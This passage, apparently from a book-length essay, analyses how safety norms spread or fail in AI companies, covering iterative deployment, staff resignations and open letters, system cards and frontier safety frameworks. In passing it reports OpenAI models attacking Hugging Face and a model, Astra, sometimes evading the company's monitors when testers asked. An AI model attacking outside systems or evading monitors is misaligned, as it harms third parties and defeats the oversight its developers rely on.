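OpenAI releases models step by step and learns from what happens, a practice it calls iterative deployment. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a company statement explaining the reasoning. According to the statement, OpenAI once expected powerful AI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated early models with more caution than their abilities warranted and declined to release GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It later came to expect a long series of gradually more useful systems, and to believe that the best way to make the next one safe is to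 learn from the current one.

When OpenAI adopted this as a stated principle, it gave reasons and rejected an alternative, so it was not taking the principle for granted. But employees who joined later may have learned it simply as the way an AI company works. The assumption most likely to go unexamined is that each failure will be small and visible enough for the company to repair it before the next.

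David Robinson attacked that assumption when he left OpenAI in October 2026, one of several safety staff to resign publicly that year. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he called iterative deployment a trial-and-error approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and wrote that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he traced the approach to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error could not lead to disaster.

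In extracts published by thezvi, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. People from those industries would have brought other ways of working, and would have found it strange to launch first and repair later. Joshua Achiam, of OpenAI, called this part of the critique "substantial and correct", adding that practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. But nuclear power and aviation became rigorous partly through accidents, so they also relied on trial and error. Robinson would answer that AI companies can borrow those lessons without repeating the accidents, and that nobody would be able to learn from an irreversible loss of control over AI.

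In The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, OpenAI's spokesperson did not defend the term "trial and error". The spokesperson said that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had already done both, which suggests that people there could think of options other than releasing a model. But it did so after the Hugging Face incident, and a company that stops only after something has gone wrong is still learning by trial and error.

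Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, criticised the term itself more strongly than Robinson did. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he recounts that his teams helped to shape the company's deployment practices and drove its first safety reports. After Robinson's essay appeared, he wrote that he regretted helping to spread the phrase, which might briefly have made sense in the era of GPT-3, an early model, but no longer did. He thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but said some were shipping products with flaws they already knew about, which sped up shipping but not learning. People meant many different things by the phrase, and he thought he should have foreseen that it would end up "giving license to sloppiness".

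Brundage's distinction shows how a respectable principle can make a risky practice look acceptable. If a team launches a model with a known flaw and calls this iterative deployment, the launch looks methodical, much as a signed waiver made a flight with damaged seals look like a matter of procedure. A manager could tell real iterative deployment from a launch that only uses the name by asking beforehand what the company expects to learn. OpenAI did learn something from the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 that its evaluations could not measure, though its users bore the consequences.

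An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told Brundage not to regret anything. Roon argued that iterative deployment was a massive success, because if the industry has now discovered that scaling models much further is too dangerous, it did so by deploying them. This defence works for flaws that only large numbers of users can reveal. It works less well for the Hugging Face incident, the strongest recent evidence of danger, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI learned about that danger by accident, when an internal test went wrong.

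By October 2026, OpenAI's own staff were arguing about the practice in public. It is less certain that it was as open to argument inside the company in the weeks before a launch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible.

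## Why engineers who see a danger stay silent, and when they speak

Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch, and their managers overruled them. In other groups nobody objects, although several members have the same worry. The cognitive account can't explain this silence, because people who keep a worry to themselves have already thought of the danger. They are guessing how others would react if they spoke up, and they may guess wrong.

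### A room full of private doubts

Pluralistic ignorance is psychologists' term for a situation in which most members of a group privately doubt something but wrongly believe that the others accept it. For example, when a lecturer asks for questions after a difficult explanation, each confused student may stay silent out of embarrassment but assume that the others are silent because they understood. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students tended to rate themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student, which meant that as a group they had misread one another.

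Suppose the engineer with the late test asks four colleagues whether the partial results are good enough. All five would privately prefer to wait until Thursday, but nobody says so, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. They now share the false normative expectation that their colleagues approve of releasing early. Once the model goes out on Tuesday, they also share the true empirical expectation that the team releases on partial results, a practice none of them wanted.

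The economist Timur Kuran described a more active version in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He called it preference falsification, which means voicing a view one does not hold because of the reactions one expects. If the lead asks five engineers in turn and each says she is comfortable with Tuesday despite private doubts, the team has five false statements instead of an ambiguous silence, and each one makes it harder for the next engineer to answer honestly.

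Kuran argued that a person deciding what to say weighs her stake in the outcome, other people's reactions, and the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. In a large group, one voice seldom changes the outcome, so the choice depends on the reactions and the discomfort. An engineer at a launch meeting of fifteen people may well think that the model will ship whatever she says and that objecting would only annoy the others.

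### How one voice can release the others

Suppose ten engineers all privately oppose releasing on partial results, but each will object openly only after a certain number of others have done so. Two of them need one other person to go first, and the other eight need 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9, respectively. Nobody will go first, so all ten stay silent, and a visitor would conclude that the team was content.

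Then one of the two boldest engineers accepts a job elsewhere and stops caring what her colleagues think, so the number of objections she needs to hear before speaking falls from one to zero. She objects, and the other bold engineer, who needed to hear one objection, adds his own. That is enough for the colleague who needed two, and so on until all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion of early releases has changed.

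The outcome is very sensitive to small differences. If the engineer who needed three others to object first had needed four, three people would have spoken instead of ten, although the average number needed would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this kind in 1978, using a riot as the main example. Kuran applied similar reasoning to Eastern Europe in 1989, when governments that had looked secure fell within months, surprising even their opponents. Such cascades are hard to predict because nobody can see other people's thresholds, though they can seem inevitable afterwards. A manager can't tell from employees' silence how close they are to open dissent.

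### Teams in which people admit mistakes

The threshold for speaking up also depends on how a team treats people who do. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared medication errors in eight hospital nursing units and found that the better-led units had more errors on record, not fewer as she had expected. The highest recorded error rate was about ten times the lowest. Edmondson suspected that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to report errors, so she sent in a research assistant who didn't know the error rates or her suspicion. The assistant found that nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in others expected blame. Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors, but a hospital that ranked its units by recorded errors could have rewarded the ones that hid them.

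Edmondson's next study, published in 1999, covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. It established the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can raise problems or admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. Teams with more psychological safety were more willing to ask for help and discuss errors, and teams that did so performed better.

Software teams show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. *Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, most of them built on Edmondson's definition. Four linked psychological safety to team performance, and others linked it to software quality through open discussion of problems. Most of the studies that measured such links relied on one questionnaire given to one set of people, so a cheerful respondent would score high on both safety and performance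 and make the link look stronger than it is. The review found no study that had asked different people about safety and performance, and only one that had tried to improve a team's psychological safety.

The review also identifies a drawback of code review. Reviewers' comments stay on record, which helps to deter shortcuts but also makes it riskier to ask a naive question or admit a mistake. In a team where people feel unsafe speaking up, engineers may censor themselves. One of the reviewed studies found that developers who felt unsafe took their questions to outside sources, while those who felt safe asked their teammates. If an engineer searches the web about a doubt over a safety test instead of asking her team, her teammates don't learn of the doubt from her.

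Psychological safety makes it easier for engineers to report problems they have noticed, but it does nothing about a danger that nobody has noticed. For example, everyone on a friendly team can be comfortable with a poor test.

### People who raised concerns before 2025

In several studies before 2025, researchers interviewed technology workers about ethical concerns, usually bias, privacy and surveillance. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) spoke to practitioners of "responsible AI", whose work is to make AI systems fair and accountable. They found that companies often acted only after outside pressure such as bad press, and that many practitioners did this work on top of their official jobs.

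David Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, whose concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. The engineers usually recognised problems but lacked the power to fix them, and some could not risk losing their salary or visa by pressing the point. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) described employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Launch dates took priority over their concerns, which were hard to express in the metrics managers used. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues who had learned to trust them. Raising an issue was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

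All three groups of researchers talked to people who already had a concern or worked on one, so they could not learn how many engineers had never noticed a danger. Their findings explain why someone who had noticed one might say nothing, often for formal or economic reasons.

By 2026 some researchers at AI companies had far more power than that. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that competition for scarce talent had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let their top researchers post fairly freely on X about rivals and the AI race. Staff said they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Engineers whom every rival wants to hire risk less by speaking up, so their threshold for doing so can be lower.

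### The letter of July 2026

Early in 2026, some of the staff who objected in public did so as they resigned. Scripps News reported two resignations in one week of February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its moves towards advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen, including in himself, how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions".

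The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* let people speak out without leaving their jobs. Published on 28 July, it asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter's website listed 1,134 signatures on the first day (count copied in akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of these, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Before the letter was published, Bloomberg reported that it was circulating, so some people must have seen it in private. Publishing a letter with a thousand names solves the problem in the threshold example, because nobody has to be the first to object.

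Some signatories had this purpose in mind. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote of helping to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at rival companies, and in China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

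Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 (24 per cent) withheld their names. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and The Hill reported that six of them (46 per cent) were anonymous. The newer letter was much safer to sign, since it criticised no company and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. This makes it more surprising that 267 people withheld their names. Those people may have feared their employers or hostile strangers, or may simply have preferred privacy.

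A signature is also weaker evidence of private opinion than it seems. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while writing that the pace of development was not yet dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good. The list kept growing after publication. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and the blogger Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. The total rise since publication was 17 per cent, which is modest for a cascade. Most of those willing to sign seem to have done so at the start.

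### "Jacob took the group chat public"

Jacob Coxon, one of those who had signed under their own names, announced on X on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that staff at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing to get there first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose measured words for the press and admitted their fears in private, according to the Turkish translation of the thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. If he was right, the people with the most influence over everyone else's expectations were engaging in preference falsification.

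Leaving was expensive for Coxon. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

Colleagues recognised Coxon's message at once. In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee told a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public, and that this was a good thing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a fuller text of his post, in which he added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.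 Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind spoke out the same week. Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed in July, so they had already taken a smaller public step.

This looks like the threshold example, but people may also have spoken because they had become more frightened. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and employees at several companies had been meeting privately since then to discuss what to do. Coxon himself cited the attack. A shared fear would make many people speak at around the same time even if none of them paid attention to the others. A cascade fits the September statements better, because they came within days of Coxon's post and some weeks after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break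 the internet*, notes that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, so its content can't explain the response.

Staff also began to organise. Two days after Coxon's post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group intended to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage. By that weekend Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed, so an engineer who made the same call the following Monday would have been agreeing with both of them.

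Fortune (2026) quotes the journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, who objected that Coxon had offered no specific instance of negligence and revealed nothing that was not already public. That is a fair criticism of the post as evidence, but specifics are also riskier to disclose. An employee can usually state a general fear without breaking a confidentiality agreement, while the details of a botched test are likely to be company secrets.

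### The dismissals, and the fears reported in November

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers because an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that some of this involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI did not name the researchers, but The Straits Times used names from the Wall Street Journal and reported that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. In September, one had written that they were unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

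The BBC understood that the company had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to its report *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling 'sensitive information'*, published by KBC. Curi presented the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance of dissent had limits. None of these reports contains evidence against the company's stated reason, but other employees could not inspect the investigation, so the effect on them depended on what they believed. Those who accepted the reason would be more careful with documents, while those who suspected another would need more colleagues to object before they spoke. In the threshold example, raising one person's threshold by one objector was enough to keep seven people quiet.

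People continued to speak out. David Robinson publicly resigned from OpenAI later that month, and in November Mills reported employees' fears about their companies' strongest models. Employees at more than one company said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Mills did not name these employees, which could mean that open dissent had become riskier since September, though people who discuss unreleased models with reporters would want anonymity in any year.

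### Whose reaction people feared

The staff who spoke in 2026 were clearly able to think about the danger. They had argued about it in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and they were not baffled when Coxon wrote about it publicly. The cognitive account would predict bafflement if the subject had been unthinkable. Schneiberg and Clemens suggested comparing public with private speech, and here the two differed as one would expect if people were holding back. Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told The New York Times that people had long kept quiet in public because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist".

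It is less clear that they feared their colleagues. Pluralistic ignorance requires people to misjudge one another's views, but the members of Anthropic's group chat agreed and knew that they agreed. Even outsiders could have had a fair idea of opinion in the field. Nolan recalls that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Pluralistic ignorance fits better between companies, since an engineer at Google had little way of knowing what people said in a chat at Anthropic, and perhaps between junior staff and the executives who sounded calm in the press.

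Anthropic's staff held back from speaking publicly. Colleagues' disapproval doesn't explain this well, because colleagues were glad that someone had spoken. The pressure more likely came from employers, investors and the wider public. Confidentiality agreements and unvested shares belong with formal sanctions, and whistleblower protections are partly meant to weaken them. The events of 2026 therefore count strongly against unthinkability. They support the broad version of the policing account, in which people watch for the reactions of anyone who matters to them, more than the narrow version about teammates.

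Staff also kept building because, by Coxon's account, each company expected a less careful rival to win if it stopped. People can all say they are afraid and still carry on if they think stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else.

### Who speaks, and about what

The people who spoke had signed a letter, answered a reporter or resigned, and many of them worked on safety, so they were not a random sample. Those with scarce skills could find another job within days, which the engineers in Widder's interviews often could not. The signature counts also leave out everyone who read the letter and declined to sign, and nobody knows how many did so from fear, disagreement or lack of interest. An outspoken researcher could work on a team where most colleagues had never seriously considered the danger.

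They also spoke mostly about catastrophe. Human extinction has been a subject of books, surveys and company mission statements for years, so an engineer thinks of it easily. The smaller test that finishes on Monday night has not been written about in this way, and it doesn't look like an existential risk. Someone who believes there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone may still approve the smaller test because her team has always handled tight weeks that way.

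Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what would come later, because he thought people under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He may have been right that no one had skipped a step yet, but it is also possible that someone had and that neither he nor anyone else in the group chat had recognised it as a step.

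## How two shared norms fared across AI companies

Two safety norms spread across the AI industry. One is to publish a safety report when releasing a model, and the other is to hold back a model that crosses a danger threshold until it has adequate safeguards. These norms are useful tests of both accounts because anyone can see when a company releases a model without a safety report, whereas colleagues may miss a skipped step inside a company. A few executives can break either norm for a whole company, so these cases are better evidence about leaders and their professional peers than about ordinary engineers.

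### Safety reports before July 2025

A safety report, usually called a system card or model card, describes how a company tested a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and what it found. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, listed six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which the company had published such findings. The company promised to continue "with each frontier model release".

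The promise left room for argument over what counts as a frontier model. That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only well after unveiling the model.

OpenAI's explanation suggests that somebody there had considered launching without a report, which counts against the cognitive account. It also suggests that OpenAI expected people to ask for one, since a company that recognised no norm would not need an excuse. Much like the smaller test that finishes on Monday night, the excuse left the rule intact but changed what it covered.

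### What xAI's critics achieved

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such cards an industry standard and pointed out that Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI.

Researchers at rival companies objected in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as companies that customarily published cards, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who spoke out about his own employer a year later, called the launch "reckless". In Bicchieri's terms, Barak was stating the empirical expectation (other companies do this) and Marks the normative one (a company ought to). Both understood what xAI had done and disapproved of it, without the bafflement people tend to show when someone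 breaks a practice they take for granted.

Their employers had an interest in embarrassing a competitor, so their criticism was not disinterested punishment. Their own companies' records might have discouraged them from speaking out. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, outsiders punished defectors less when both players had defected, yet Barak criticised xAI only months after OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. He may have thought that omitting a card for a lesser model was different from publishing nothing about a company's most capable one.

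Later that summer xAI published a risk management framework and its first model card. This timing is consistent with peer criticism having worked, but xAI had other reasons to publish. It was one of sixteen companies that had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and European Union obligations for makers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. The criticism may have determined only when xAI published documents it would have had to publish anyway.

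The contents of xAI's safety framework were weak. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's standard for the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, which required only that the model lie in fewer than half the cases of a test called MASK. The critique also argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misbehaviour. Outsiders can easily see whether a report exists but can't watch the testing behind it, so a company under this kind of pressure, like the supermarket cashiers, has most reason to improve what its critics can see.

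A later assessment suggests that xAI changed little else. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. For sharing information, xAI received a D, Anthropic a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B− each. The grades average the experts' judgements, and the institute campaigns on AI risk, but the lack of a procedure linking thresholds to release decisions is a fairly concrete fault.

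By September 2026 the norm looked healthier at OpenAI. The company published a system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days later, according to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI could have left these findings out if it had wanted only to be seen publishing something.

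By then, the law could also explain why companies published reports. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and in May OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how its practices met that law and the European code. Companies that publish reports under legal pressure might have done so anyway, as several did before 2025, but it is no longer possible to tell from their conduct.

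### Exceptions in the promise to hold back

Frontier safety frameworks spread the promise to hold back. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Twelve companies had one by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

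From the start, companies worried about what would happen if they stopped and their rivals did not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how Anthropic's exception for this case widened between the first and second versions of its policy. OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Google DeepMind put its version in an introductory passage of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the wording is the same in the September 2025 and April 2026 versions.

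| Date | Company | What the text provides if rivals do not hold back |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous system without comparable ones, but must stay more protective than that rival |
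| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Some measures reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It keeps its current protections whatever rivals do, but promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are also careful |

OpenAI had also changed its basic rule for releasing models. It had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025), but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken steps to reduce the danger.

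A written exception affects the two mechanisms differently. Anyone who consults the framework when a model nears a threshold will read that rivals' conduct can justify lower safeguards, so the company will almost certainly consider this option, and any protection that came from not thinking of it is lost. But OpenAI may use its exception only if it confirms the rival's conduct, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly acknowledges the change. In the policing formula, public acknowledgement raises the chance of being noticed to 1, whereas a company that lowered its safeguards quietly might expect a much lower chance. A clause like this can still deter a company from lowering its safeguards, provided that the company obeys the disclosure rule and that the people who read the announcement care.

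### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

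Anthropic's main argument was that a careful company that paused would hand the lead to less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. The post also said that no company could implement some of the strongest security measures alone.

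The old policy seems to have worked well for safeguards that Anthropic could afford. The company called it an "internal forcing function" because requiring safeguards before launch made their importance clear to a growing staff. To comply, Anthropic built better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons, and in May 2025 it activated the stricter protections that the policy required. But Williams and Freund explain that the policy also gave the company a reason not to notice danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have triggered very costly measures or a pause.

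Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees using that image more than a dozen times and inviting him to hold the company to it. He also argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

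Karnofsky has the better case on the text, because the document did contain the exceptions. But a norm depends on expectations, and if the critic's recollection is right, many employees expected Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did, which was stricter than what the document said. When the company rewrote the document, it also told those employees, and everyone at rival companies, not to expect it to pause alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asked why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

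Williams and Freund also worried that others would use the revision as an excuse, but they came to think that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which one rationalisation leads to the next, much as one small departure led to another at NASA. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's revision can't have caused all of this, since OpenAI wrote its exception ten months earlier.

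Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that its model is safe. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all five met it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the promise would usually not apply.

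The promise is consistent with the preferences of Bicchieri's norm-followers, who most want everyone to wait but will not wait alone. A company that cared only about winning would treat its rivals' restraint as a chance to pull ahead. But Anthropic gives up nothing until the promise's condition is met, so the promise is weak evidence of what the company prefers.

Competition can explain the weakened pledges without any appeal to norms. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

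### The pauses of 2026

Competition less easily explains what OpenAI did that summer. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it planned to release next. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned training run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

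Astra was not involved in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. This level means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra on 3 September, at first restricting the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

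OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it acknowledged delays to its research. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not join its training pause. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and maintained that no pause was necessary with the safeguards it described, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

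OpenAI's framework is part of the explanation. It requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model at the Critical level. But OpenAI's leaders have the final say on whether safeguards are sufficient, and they could have declared the existing ones good enough. They could also have changed the rule. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, the company expected to update it before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra arrived. OpenAI also did not use the framework's exception for rivals' conduct, though it might have struggled to, because Anthropic had also restricted its most dangerous model, Mythos.

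Self-interest explains some of the rest. After the Hugging Face attack, a second incident could have led to lawsuits or frightened investors shortly before an expected stock market listing. California's law gave OpenAI another reason to follow its own framework. The pause was brief, and the company continued its other research and product work.

The policing account has some support too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Its heads of ethics and of safety systems had already left. Staff with scarce skills can penalise a company heavily by leaving, even if they have no formal authority. But this is one outsider's interpretation, and OpenAI did not give the risk of departures as a reason. Sam Altman's explanation, that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outpaced safety,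 was closer to conviction.

If the cognitive account were right, continuing to train Astra should not have occurred to OpenAI's leaders as a real option. That is hard to believe when Anthropic was publicly defending its decision to carry on with its own models. The framework may have affected people's thinking in another way, by making pausing an option that someone could raise. NASA never considered the case for grounding the shuttle. OpenAI had a document, written years earlier, before any model was so capable, that specified a level of danger and required action when a model reached it, so nobody had to come up with the idea of stopping while competing with other companies.

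Governments can also hold a model back by order, without any shared norm. Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security. The model would have been withdrawn even if all of Anthropic's engineers had disagreed with the order.

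## Organisational design if norms work by removing options

If the cognitive account is right, a manager should want shortcuts never to come up. A speech about the dangers of releasing on partial results may make engineers warier, but they also learn from it that people do this. The manager would do better to arrange the work so that the careful course is the default and new staff learn it as the normal way to do the job.

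### Defaults and routines

A default is what happens if nobody intervenes. Suppose a company's release software starts the full safety test as soon as a team submits a model, and sets the launch date for one day after the test is expected to finish. The engineer with the late test has no decision to make, because the launch date moves when the test does. She can still ask for a smaller test if she thinks of it.

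A form that offers a choice between a full and a reduced test, with "full" already ticked, also sets a default, and most people would probably leave it ticked. But everyone who fills in the form learns that a reduced test exists, so on the cognitive account the form should not offer the choice.

Routines do the same for tasks that people carry out themselves. Habits develop around problems that recur in a recognisable form, so a company that wants waiting to become automatic should run its test the same way at every release, including minor ones that might need only a shorter test. This uses time and computing power on models that hardly need the full test. The routine should also be easy to follow, because groups in the number game that MacNeil and Sherif describe soon swapped a complicated procedure for a simpler one.

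*Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, a summary of a preprint, questions whether routines can do much in this industry. Most safety cultures use checklists and drills for present dangers, whereas many AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people outside the company. This is a good reason not to expect a checklist for preventing catastrophe, but a weaker objection to routines for the small tasks on which larger judgements depend, such as reading logs or confirming that a test ran to the end.

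### The surgical checklist

The best evidence on whether fixed routines make skilled people's work safer comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization published guidelines for safe operations, which researchers condensed into a 19-item checklist. The operating team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, they confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the number of sponges.

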